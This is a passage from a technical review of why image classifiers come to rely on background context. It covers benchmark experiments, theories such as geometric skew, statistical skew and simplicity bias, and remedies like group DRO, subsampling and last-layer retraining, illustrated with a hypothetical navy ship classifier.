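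When the network starts to use the digit depends on the training setup. Hidayat's main results use squared error as the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, accuracy with eight backgrounds was 33 points lower. Two larger networks scored only 13.0% and 26.6% with eight backgrounds, even after Hidayat excluded runs in which such networks failed to learn the original task.

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) broke the link between object and background in much more realistic pictures. The researchers used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of places, and used a captioning program to discard pictures without a visible dog.

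In the one-to-one design, each breed has its own background. In the hardest version, between 87% and 97% of each breed's training pictures have that background, which is a jungle for bulldogs, mountains for dachshunds, snow for Labradors and a desert for corgis. The rest show the dogs on a beach. In the test pictures, each breed appears against another breed's background, with all the bulldogs on mountains and all the dachshunds in snow.

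The many-to-many design links pairs of breeds to pairs of places. In training, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and in snow, while Labradors and corgis appear on mountains and in deserts. In the test, the two pairs of breeds swap places. The background in a training picture narrows the answer to two breeds but doesn't show which one is correct, so the network has to learn something about the dogs. If it still used the background to choose the pair, it would get every test picture wrong.

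Lynch and colleagues report these accuracies for a ResNet-18 after standard training. Guessing would give 25%.

| Design | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 72.2% | 69.9% | 65.7% |
| Many-to-many | 72.5% | 51.4% | 47.0% |

The network clearly learned something about the dogs, since a classifier that used only the background would score close to zero. But the lowest figures are not typical of standard training, because Lynch and colleagues tried various combinations of breeds and places and set the difficulty levels by how well a standard classifier did on them. They offer no theoretical reason why some combinations are harder. Unlike Waterbirds, which has a few training examples of each pairing it tests, this test uses pairings that never occur in training.

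### Removing the object or its usual companion

An object's context can also include other objects. Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, tested the effect of this context by removing objects from photographs in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which annotators have outlined each object. From a photograph of a desk, for example, they made one version without the keyboard and others that kept the keyboard but lacked the monitor or another object. A separate network filled the gaps with plausible background.

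A keyboard classifier should score every version of a photograph that includes the keyboard higher than the version without it. Across all 80 kinds of object, the classifier violated this rule in 34% of cases. In one photograph, it scored the desk at 4.67 without the keyboard and at 1.99 with the keyboard but no monitors. The rule is strict, because a single badly scored version counts as a violation and photographs with many objects have many versions. When Shetty and colleagues instead compared the score of the version without the object with the average score of the others, the violation rate was 24%.

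Classifiers with good ordinary scores could still have this dependence. The classifier for computer mice had an average precision of 0.88, where 1 means that it ranks every picture with a mouse above every picture without one, but it broke the rule in more than 90% of cases.

The editing might itself have confused the networks, so Shetty and colleagues also checked the effect of context in unedited photographs. They used a network that labels every pixel as road, sidewalk, car and so on. Removing cars substantially changed its labelling of roads in 21% of the edited photographs and of sidewalks in 22%. In unedited photographs, the overlap between the sidewalks it labelled and the true ones was 0.67 when there were cars and 0.40 when there were none, where 1 is a perfect match. Streets without cars probably differ from other streets in other ways too, so this comparison isn't conclusive on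 its own, but it agrees with the results from the edited photographs. Removing most objects also had little effect on the labelling of most others, which is further evidence that the editing itself didn't cause the errors.

The average effect on whole-image classification was much smaller than the mouse example suggests. When Shetty and colleagues trained only on photographs with at least two kinds of object, mean average precision on photographs of a single object fell from 0.62 to 0.58. Part of that drop must come from the smaller training set (30,000 photographs instead of 39,000), since performance on photographs with several objects also fell, from 0.57 to 0.55. These figures are averages over 80 kinds of object, so they don't show how severely the classifier depended on companion objects for some of them.

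### How few examples can teach a link

In Waterbirds and Spawrious, most training images support the link between label and background. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) tested how few examples a network needs to learn a spurious link. They added a fixed pattern to a few examples of one class in three standard small-image datasets, each with 50,000 or 60,000 training examples. They then added the same pattern to test images and counted how often this raised the predicted probability of that class by more than a set amount.

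One to three marked examples were enough to produce a significant rise when a strong noise pattern covered the whole image. Small, localised patterns had weaker effects. Across all the networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of the three collections, accuracy on ordinary test images stayed between 87.6% and 89.3%. When the researchers put the patterns on test images from the other classes, some patterns lowered accuracy even in networks trained without them. Only the further fall in accuracy, which began at around 10 to 100 marked training examples, is due to learning.

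An artificial pattern that is identical every time is probably easier to learn than a real context. To test real contexts, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri used NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 classes of object in six contexts such as autumn, grass and water. In each trial they removed one context from the training set, then put back a few photographs of a single class in that context. Putting back ten photographs significantly increased the number of other objects that the network mistook for that class in only five of the nine trials.

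The navy could have this problem when it adds to its archive. If the only ten photographs of ships in ice all show foreign ships, the classifier may learn to call any ship in ice foreign. A random held-out split would contain about two of these photographs, which would also show foreign ships and so would not reveal the error. Adding a few one-sided examples of a context can thus give the archive misleading evidence where it previously had none.

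### Combinations that never appear in training

The archive may have no pictures of the navy's own ships in foreign waters, or only side views of one class of frigate. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) studied missing viewpoints in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*. They arranged their pictures in a square grid, with a row for each kind of object and a column for each viewpoint. One dataset consisted of photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable, and another of 15,000 realistic computer renderings of five car models in street scenes. In each grid they set aside one cell per row and column for testing, so the training data included every object and every viewpoint, but not those pairings.

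Madan and colleagues then trained networks on more and more of the remaining cells while keeping the total number of pictures constant. Training on more combinations substantially improved accuracy on pairings the networks had never seen. Accuracy on familiar pairings fell somewhat, since the networks had fewer pictures of each. The researchers checked that the improvement did not come simply from training viewpoints being closer to the test viewpoints.

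A held-out split can therefore mislead in another way. If the navy has the budget for 10,000 photographs, it can take many photographs of a few combinations of object and context, or a few photographs of many combinations. If each collection is tested on photographs held out from it, the narrower one may look better, although the broader one would prepare the classifier better for new combinations.

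A network's design can also affect accuracy on familiar and unseen pairings in opposite ways. Madan and colleagues compared one network that identified both object and viewpoint with two separate networks, one for each task. The shared network did as well or slightly better on familiar pairings, but the separate networks did much better on unseen ones. Doubling the shared network's width did not close the gap, so size alone did not explain the separate networks' advantage.

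Later work confirms that the variety of training images matters more than their quantity. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) used a similar grid for pairs of properties such as shape and colour. Adding more pictures of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on unseen ones, but adding more values of each property and more combinations did. The researchers chose the best version of each network by its score on the unseen combinations, which no developer could do, so poor model selection does not explain the networks' failures.

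They also prove that if a network represents each picture as a sum of separate parts, one for its shape and one for its colour, then two combinations for each shape and each colour are enough for it to handle all the rest. Mahajan and colleagues use a similar additive assumption to reconstruct a missing group. In the experiments, networks came close to this additive representation only after training on highly varied combinations, so the theorem does not justify using only two combinations per value when training from scratch.

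Accuracy also depends on how much a new combination differs from those in the training data. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 networks on six datasets of mostly artificial images. The networks had to name several attributes of each picture, such as size, shape and colour, and the researchers varied how many of these a test picture shared with its nearest training example. Almost every network was perfect on familiar combinations. Accuracy usually fell as test pictures shared fewer attributes with the training examples, and no network could handle attribute values it had never seen. For a navy's classifier, one of the navy's own frigates in a foreign port would be easier to recognise if the training archive included the navy's own destroyers in that port.

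### Cause, frequency and the objection to pasted pictures

Comparisons that change only the training data give the clearest evidence of cause. When Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri marked three of 50,000 images, the marks were the only systematic difference between the networks. Madan and colleagues kept the number of pictures constant and changed which combinations they showed. These experiments show that the mix of objects and contexts in training can cause a network to fail on other mixes. Comparing photographs from two real ports would give less direct evidence, because ports differ in many ways at once.

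A bird pasted onto a forest may look unnatural, but this is unlikely to explain why networks trained on Waterbirds fail, because every bird in the dataset is a cut-out, in both common and rare groups and in both training and test images. The concern is stronger for models that never trained on such pictures. *SpurLens* (2025) raises it for multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, and still finds significant performance gaps between backgrounds on Waterbirds in every model examined. That result alone can't separate the effect of the background from the effect of an odd-looking picture.

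*Noise or Signal* (2020) tests the effect of background by pasting objects from nine broad ImageNet classes onto new backgrounds. In one test set, the background comes from another picture of the same class. In the other, it comes from a picture of a randomly chosen class. Both sets contain pasting artefacts, so these cannot account for a difference between them. Five networks pre-trained on all of ImageNet were 6 to 14 percentage points less accurate with random-class backgrounds than with same-class ones. For five networks trained only on the nine classes, the drop was 13 to 22 points. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses a stricter match, comparing pairs of pictures in which the object has the same pixels, size and position.

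Matching does not make the pictures natural, so the alternative is to find real photographs of unusual scenes. In *FOCUS*, Kattakinda and Feizi (2022) used search engines to collect about 21,000 photographs of ten kinds of object in common and uncommon settings. For ships, they found 1,606 photographs on water and 105 on grass. All eight well-known models they tested were less accurate in uncommon settings, by 21.6 to 29.8 percentage points. But the uncommon settings include fog and snow, which can hide the object as well as change its surroundings. The researchers also could not photograph the same ship in both places, so some of the gap may come from pictures that are harder for any classifier.

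The laboratory figures are weak evidence of how often such failures happen elsewhere. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues chose the 95% link and used oceans and forests, which are easy to tell apart. A real archive may have a weaker link, a less distinctive background or objects that are easier to recognise, and any of these could make the failure milder. The failure could also be worse if the archive has no counterexamples or the ships are small and hazy. Estimating how often a deployed classifier will fail requires knowing which combinations it will meet and how common they will be. These experiments can't show that, because the experimenters set the proportions themselves.

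## Theory of why training comes to rely on context

In the navy's archive, 99% of the ships photographed in foreign waters are foreign. When haze hides the hull in such a photograph, "foreign" is the best guess, and it will be right 99 times in 100 if haze is equally common for all ships. A classifier that learns to answer this way has learned a real pattern in the archive. It fails when the fleet deploys and half the haze-obscured ships in those waters are the navy's own, because it still answers as if 99% were foreign.

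A core feature can also be visible but noisy. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, give an example with two measurements, one of the core feature and one of the context. Each equals the label, +1 or −1, plus Gaussian noise. The most accurate classifier for the training distribution adds the two measurements, each divided by the variance of its noise:

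$$\text{answer} = \operatorname{sign}\left(\frac{x_{\text{core}}}{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2} + \frac{x_{\text{context}}}{\sigma_{\text{context}}^2}\right).$$

The paper prints the standard deviations without squares, but comparing the likelihoods of the two labels shows that they should be squared. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 for the core feature and 2 for the context. A classifier that uses only the core feature is 84.1% accurate, and one that uses both is 86.8% accurate. If the link between context and label reverses, the combined classifier drops to 74.9%, while the core-only classifier stays at 84.1%. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, where relying on context can lower the loss on new data from the training distribution.

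As the noise in the core feature shrinks to zero, so does the best classifier's relative reliance on context. This explanation therefore doesn't account for reliance on context when the core feature alone determines the label. For example, a bird's body determines whether it is a waterbird, yet networks trained on Waterbirds still use the background.

### Four points that do not fail

Nagarajan and colleagues studied why training comes to rely on context, using tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, the core feature determines the label perfectly and keeps the same distribution when the context changes. The context takes only two values in training, has its own coordinate in the input, and is unrelated to the core feature among examples with the same label. They studied linear classifiers, which multiply each input coordinate by a weight, add up the results, and classify by the sign of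 the total.

In the simplest case, the core feature is +1 for own ships and −1 for foreign ships, and the context is +1 in home waters and −1 abroad, so the four groups are the corners of a square. The margin of an example is its label times the classifier's score, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The size of a set of weights, called their norm, is the square root of the sum of their squares. The maximum-margin classifier is the one with the smallest norm that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. When a linear rule can separate the two labels, gradient descent on the usual losses converges to the maximum-margin classifier, given unlimited time.

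Common examples have a margin of $w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{context}}$ and rare ones a margin of $w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{context}}$. The smallest weights that make both margins at least 1 are a core weight of 1 and a context weight of 0. The maximum-margin classifier therefore gives context no weight, even if only one photograph in a million shows a rare combination, because it depends on which points are present, not on how many copies there are.

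Without any rare examples, the weights only have to sum to 1, and the smallest-norm solution gives each feature a weight of 0.5. When the context reverses, their contributions cancel and the score is zero. This explains why a classifier relies on context when some combinations of object and context are missing from training. When those combinations are present but rare, the four-point example predicts no failure, although real networks do fail.

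### Geometric skew

Unlike the four points, real photographs vary in how hard they are to classify. Nagarajan and colleagues trained maximum-margin classifiers to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 50,000 random features computed from each image. The more digits a classifier had to fit, the larger its weights had to be. The researchers do not explain this growth, but they suspect that larger samples contain more unusual, difficult cases. In the navy's archive, the 100 photographs of rare combinations might nearly all show a clear profile, while the 9,900 common ones would include ships that are far away, half hidden or seen from behind.

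Suppose a classifier that uses only the hull needs weights of norm 50 to fit every photograph, but only norm 2 to fit the rare ones. It can fit the archive with a smaller norm by also giving the waters a weight of 1, which provides a margin of 1 on every common photograph. On the rare photographs the waters now subtract 1, so the hull has to contribute 2 to keep a margin of 1, which takes hull weights of norm 4. If these hull weights do not lower the margin on the common photographs, the whole classifier has norm $\sqrt{1^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.1$ instead of 50.

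The maximum-margin classifier's weights can have a norm of at most 4.1, which limits how little it can use the waters. If the context weight $w$ is below 1, the hull must contribute at least $1 - w$ on every photograph, which requires weights of norm at least $50(1 - w)$. To keep the norm within 4.1, $w$ must be at least 0.92.

Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two norms a geometric skew. Let $r$ be the norm needed to fit the rare examples by core features divided by the norm needed to fit all examples that way. In simplified form, and for a context feature that takes the values +1 and −1, their theorem is

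$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{context}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

In the example, $r = 2/50 = 0.04$, so the context weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the context changes the score by twice that weight, which turns a margin of 1 into −0.2 or less. The direct calculation gives −0.84. The two figures differ because the theorem is looser than the argument behind it, and the researchers say they did not intend its bounds to be tight. The lower bound is positive only when $r$ is below 0.25. When $r$ is close to 1, the upper bound becomes the more informative one. At $r = 0.9$, it limits the context weight to at most 0.11.

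The researchers also tested the idea by training a linear classifier to predict obesity from a table of data about people's bodies and habits. In the original data, public transport use had almost no link with the label, and the maximum-margin classifier made no mistakes on the test set. They then selected 581 training examples in which public transport use agreed with the label and 10 in which it did not. The classifier trained on these examples gave public transport about 15 times as large a share of its weights as the first one had. It scored 99.5% on test examples that followed the pattern and 57.2% on those that broke it.

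Memorisation can also make a small group easy to fit. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a setup similar to the four-point example, with a context feature ten times as large as the core feature and 298 added inputs of pure noise. The context agreed with the label in 90% of the 1,000 training examples. A linear classifier fitted all 1,000, although the core feature alone would have been enough to do so. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time when the context agreed with the label and about 30% of the time when it did not.

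The classifier can use the noise to identify its rare training examples individually. Puli and colleagues construct weights that do this by multiplying each rare example's noise pattern by its label and adding up the results. The margin these weights add to a rare example grows in proportion to the number of noise inputs $d$, while their accidental effect on any other example grows only as $\sqrt{d}$. With enough noise inputs, the classifier can therefore memorise the rare examples without disturbing its predictions for the others, which it can classify by context. They prove that the maximum-margin classifier depends more on context than on the core feature if the rare group is small enough, there are enough noise inputs and the context feature is large enough. In the same model, a classifier that gave every training example an equal margin would use only the core feature, provided there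 are fewer inputs than examples.

### Statistical skew

A classifier that would eventually ignore the context can still be using it when gradient descent stops. In the four-point example, all the weights start at zero, so every example has the same influence on the first step. Let $p$ be the share of examples in which context agrees with label. Those examples push the context weight up and the others push it down, so the net push is proportional to $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$. In the navy's archive $p$ is 0.99, so the first step raises the context weight 98% as much as the core weight.

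Later steps correct this very slowly. For the exponential loss, which is $e^{-\text{margin}}$ and behaves much like the usual one, Nagarajan and colleagues solve for the weights exactly. After training time $t$,

$$w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{context}} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{context}} = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t).$$

The context weight keeps rising towards $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 2.3 for the archive, while the core weight grows without limit. The ratio of context weight to core weight falls slowly, roughly as $1/\ln t$, because examples the classifier already gets right have little loss left to reduce and so barely change the weights.

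| Training time $t$ | Context weight ÷ core weight, $p = 0.75$ | Context weight ÷ core weight, $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect statistical skew. In the four-point example, the skew alone causes no errors. The core weight is always larger than the context weight, so the classifier gets even the rare combinations right as long as the context feature is no stronger than in training. At $t = 10{,}000$ and $p = 0.99$, the context would have to be more than three times as strong as in training to change the classifier's answer. A very distinctive foreign port might do that, and a partly hidden hull would have a similar effect.

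Most datasets have both skews, so the researchers isolated the statistical one in an experiment. They took 30,000 images of digits and made two copies of each, adding a context feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. This control set had neither skew. They then duplicated images from the agreeing half until it was ten times as large as the other half. Duplicates leave the maximum-margin classifier unchanged, so any extra reliance on context had to come from the path that training took. A fully connected network trained on the duplicated set was more vulnerable to changes in the strength of the context feature, or in its link with the label, than one trained on the control set. A ResNet gave the same result on CIFAR-10, with a coloured line as the context.

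*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds a similar factor, $2\alpha - 1$, in how quickly the context feature affects predictions at the start of training. In its analysis, progress on the common group always slows after the start, while progress on the rare group can speed up if the context feature is strong enough.

### Simple features first

In both kinds of skew, the core feature can be as easy to use as the context. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, argue that networks prefer whichever feature is simpler. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to sort the examples by that feature alone. One piece is enough if the feature is above zero for all the positive examples and below zero for all the negative ones. If the labels alternate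 in five bands, the boundary needs four pieces.

The researchers proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one simple feature and one three-band feature, ends up relying almost entirely on the simple one, even though either feature is enough to determine the label. They also ran an experiment with images that each had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard networks reached 100% accuracy. Swapping the photographs at random did not change their answers, but swapping the digits reduced them to guessing. One of the four designs scored 95.4% when it had only the photographs, so the photographs were not too difficult to learn from.

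In another experiment, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of several seven-band features could give 100%. Fully connected networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on held-out examples. When trained without that feature, they learned the others and scored 100%. A developer who saw only the 95% score would have had no reason to suspect that a better rule was available.

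Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features in real images are simple. This is plausible for the colour of the sea, which seems simpler than the arrangement of a ship's masts, but less so for a context such as a particular harbour. Their demonstrations used artificial data, partly because features are hard to define in ordinary photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point to the same difficulty and rigorously define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that the bias can harm a group even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcut, because some groups are more complex for the model than others.

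More recent theory describes how a simple context feature competes with a complex core feature during training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) use a core feature made of two inputs, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the two are equal, so neither input helps predict it without the other. A third input, the context, agrees with the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse a two-layer network trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), without the simplifications that earlier proofs needed.

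The context feature grows exponentially from early in training and soon gives the common examples large margins. Those examples then have almost no loss, so they contribute little to learning the core feature. If $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on the common examples and to 0% on the rare ones. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the core feature without the context.

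If the rare share stays constant, the rare examples can eventually turn training around. The network gets them badly wrong, so they keep pushing the context weights down and the core weights up. In an idealised version with a single neuron, the core feature grows at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda},$$

which is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are rare and 0.09 when 1% are. So the navy's archive would teach the hull about four times more slowly than one with ten times the share of rare photographs. In simulations with a large enough rare share, the network did learn the core feature, but it kept the context feature too, in separate neurons. If that also happens in large networks, retraining only the last layer might be enough to shift the balance between them. LaBonte and Muthukumar describe their results for a constant rare share as preliminary.

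### Model size and memorisation

A network with enough parameters can fit its training examples perfectly in many ways, and a larger network has more room to memorise exceptions. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested whether this makes larger models worse on rare groups. Unlike in standard training, they gave the rare examples extra weight in the loss so that every group counted equally.

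Average accuracy rose with model size, but worst-group accuracy fell. On CelebA, the narrowest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while networks large enough to fit every training example scored below 40%. On Waterbirds, the models were linear classifiers on random features of the images. Their worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4% with 90 features, and was at most 57.6% for classifiers large enough to fit every training example.

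They explain this by the number of examples a model has to memorise. In their simulation, 300 of 3,000 training examples were rare and the core feature was noisy. Even the best rule based on the core feature would be right only about 84% of the time, leaving about 480 examples to memorise, while a rule based on the context would leave only the 300 rare ones. If the groups were equal, the context rule would leave 1,500 examples, far more than the core rule. The results fit this explanation. Larger models did worse on the worst group when 90% of the examples were common, but better when the groups were equal. A small model can't memorise the exceptions, so it has to learn the core feature when training gives those exceptions extra weight.

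Giving some training examples extra weight loses its effect in a large model, which can reduce the loss on every example to nearly zero whatever the weights. The theory of geometric skew also predicts this, because giving an example ten times the weight is like adding nine copies of it, and copies do not change the maximum-margin classifier.

Sagawa and colleagues found that standard training gave poor worst-group accuracy at every model size, so these results don't show that larger models do worse under standard training. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) tested a wide range of settings and found that, under standard training, larger models did no worse on the worst group and sometimes did better. Models pretrained on other data improved with size, while models trained from scratch held steady. A model can also rely on context when it has fewer weights than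 training examples, as Puli and colleagues' linear classifier did with 300 weights and 1,000 examples.

### Context with no link to the label

A network can learn context that carries no information about the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, studied data in which core features determine the label and background features vary independently of it. No combination of label and background is rare, so the data has neither kind of skew.

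The cause is the on–off behaviour of neurons. The commonest type, the ReLU, passes on its input when this is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Early in training, many neurons come to switch on for one label only. Take a neuron that switches on for own ships, and let $z_j \ge 0$ be the strength of some background feature, such as a bright sky. The change in the neuron's weight for that feature is proportional to

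$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{1}_{\text{own}} - \mathbf{1}_{\text{foreign}})\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{neuron on}}\; z_j\big].$$

If the neuron were always on, own and foreign ships would contribute equally and cancel out, because the sky is equally bright for both. Since it is nearly always off for foreign ships, only own ships contribute, and each one makes the neuron respond slightly more to bright sky. Under a dark sky, the neuron's input may then fall below zero even when the hull is in plain view, so the evidence from the hull is lost. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their model a two-layer network reaches almost zero loss on the training distribution but still has a substantial loss when the background features change sign. They also prove that a linear network avoids the problem.

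This models new contexts rather than rare combinations, because the reversed background values never occur in training. The shift is also severe, since every background feature reverses at once.

To get evidence from deep networks, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to copy the internal representations of CLIP and other models that had learned from much more varied data. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar data but worse under distribution shift. On test sets derived from ImageNet, they closed only about half of the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the originals. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain the difference, since any that the originals had absorbed would affect the copies too. But the copies were trained to match the originals only on training images, and two networks that match on those images can differ on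 others for many reasons. The experiment is therefore compatible with feature contamination but doesn't rule out other explanations.

An experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs, making 99.9% of the training pictures bluish and the rest greenish, whatever the animal. When all the test pictures were greenish, a ResNet's accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points. The researchers attribute this to a hidden correlation between the animal and the difference between the blue and green channels. That difference is a faint picture of the animal, which helps the network classify bluish pictures but misleads it on greenish ones. So they treat the failure as geometric skew, with the greenish pictures as the rare group. Accuracy fell less when 10% of the training pictures were greenish, which fits their account but does not rule out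 contamination.

### Conflicting predictions and deep networks

The accounts differ on what would stop a network from relying on context. The navy could copy its rare photographs until all four groups were the same size, or take enough new ones. The network might also not rely on context if the context were no simpler to recognise than the hull.

| Account | After copying rare photographs | After taking new rare photographs | If context is no simpler than the hull |
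|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric skew | Reliance remains | Reliance mostly goes | Reliance remains |
| Statistical skew | Reliance goes | Reliance goes | Reliance remains |
| Simplicity bias | Unclear for networks that can memorise | Reliance goes | Reliance goes |
| Feature contamination | Reliance remains | Reliance remains | Reliance remains |

These mechanisms can operate together, so a result that supports one seldom refutes another. The findings on margins conflict more sharply. Nagarajan et al. and Puli et al. argue that a preference for large margins leads a linear classifier to rely on the context. In Shah et al.'s data, however, the rule with the largest margin would combine all the features, but the networks used only the simplest. These findings may concern different kinds of margin. Shah et al. measure how far an input must move before the classifier's answer changes, while the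 linear theory considers how large the weights must be to achieve a given margin. The two measures are equivalent for a linear classifier but not necessarily for a deep network.

Nagarajan and colleagues' upper bounds show that, in their easy tasks, a linear classifier relies on context only if one of the two skews is present. But the ResNet, a deep network, was not completely robust to changes in the coloured line even when trained on the CIFAR-10 control set, which had neither skew. The researchers suspect further causes in how neural networks learn features, and feature contamination could be one of them.

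The premise of geometric skew holds only partly for deep networks. A deep network has no single norm that plays the same role, so Nagarajan and colleagues measured how far its weights moved from their starting values. This distance grew with the number of training examples for a fully connected network on digits, and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 trained with a constant step size. The distance levelled off with a different training algorithm and a shrinking step size.

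None of these theorems predicts how accurate a ResNet-50 will be on a navy's ships abroad. Calculating $r$, for example, requires removing the context from every photograph and fitting a model to what is left. This is easy when the context is a coloured line that the researchers drew, but Nagarajan and colleagues note that the field has no datasets in which the context is both natural and measurable in this way.

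## Experiments that change the data or the training method

The explanations for why networks rely on context predict different results for attempts to fix the problem. If rare photographs count for too little in the average loss, giving them more weight should be enough. If the network memorises them, extra weight should do little until something stops the memorising. If the network never learned to recognise features of the object itself, such as a ship's hull, adjusting its last layer could not help. Researchers have tried all these repairs, mostly on Waterbirds and CelebA, where networks trained in the standard way do badly on waterbirds on land and blond men, respectively.

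### Training for the worst group

Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. It needs a group label on every training example.

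This objective has little effect on a network that fits every training example, because the loss is already close to zero in every group, even the worst. Sagawa and colleagues compared the worst-group test accuracy of group DRO and standard training in three conditions.

| Condition | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, standard | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
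| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

On CelebA, group DRO made no difference until a penalty or early stopping kept the network from fitting the training data perfectly. It then more than doubled worst-group accuracy. The explanation fits Waterbirds less well, because group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points there even with the usual settings. Perhaps the group weights affected which features the network learned before its training loss approached zero.

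The rise from 21.3% to 84.6% on Waterbirds also overstates the benefit of group DRO, because the strong penalty had lowered standard training's worst-group accuracy from 60.0%. Compared with standard training at its usual settings, group DRO with the penalty raised worst-group accuracy by about 25 points and lowered average accuracy by less than one point.

With the penalty, standard training did poorly on waterbirds on land, while group DRO correctly classified at least 97.5% of the training pictures in every group. Some memorisation remained, since accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points higher on training pictures than on new ones, compared with 1.0 point higher in the largest group.

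Group DRO can't help with an unseen combination, because a group without examples has no loss to include in the maximum. Suppose the navy's archive has no images of its own ships abroad, and a classifier labels a ship "own" only when the image shows one of the navy's hulls in home waters. The classifier is right about all three groups in the archive, so group DRO won't correct it, and it will label every own ship abroad "foreign".

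### Discarding or reweighting common examples

A simpler remedy is to make the groups equal in size. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested two ways to do this. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 training pictures in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. Reweighting keeps all the data but draws examples from small groups more often. Both methods need group labels for the training data.

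Subsampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, compared with 87.1% and 86.9% for group DRO in the same experiments. A network trained on less than 5% of the data could therefore do about as well on the rare groups as one trained with group DRO.

Comparing the two kinds of balancing also tests the theory of geometric skew, which predicts that repeating rare examples does not change the classifier that training converges to, whereas removing common ones does. With fewer common examples, a classifier should need no larger weights to fit them than to fit the rare ones, so it should gain little from using the context. Idrissi and colleagues repeated their comparison using only models with weak regularisation, meaning a small penalty and no early stopping. Averaged over four datasets, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10.3 for group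 DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampling. The theorems cover linear classifiers, but deep networks followed the same pattern.

Subsampling worked much less well on MultiNLI, where it reached 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for group DRO. Only about 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation, so the network has to learn a great deal besides the shortcut, and Idrissi and colleagues suggest that discarding so much data does more harm than good. The navy could have the same problem, because balancing its archive would leave 50 photographs in each group, 200 in all, which is very few for learning to recognise hulls. If one group were empty, neither discarding nor repeating photographs could balance the archive.

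### Retraining only the last layer

The layers of a network before the last one turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer scores each label by multiplying the features by weights and adding up the results. A network might therefore fail because the features do not describe the object, or because the last layer gives too much weight to the wrong features.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated these possibilities. They trained a network in the standard way, then replaced its last layer with one trained on a small set containing equal numbers of images from each group. They left the other layers unchanged. The balanced set had 133 images per group for Waterbirds and 182 for CelebA. They trained the new layer on ten such sets, selected at random, and averaged the results.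 Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each.

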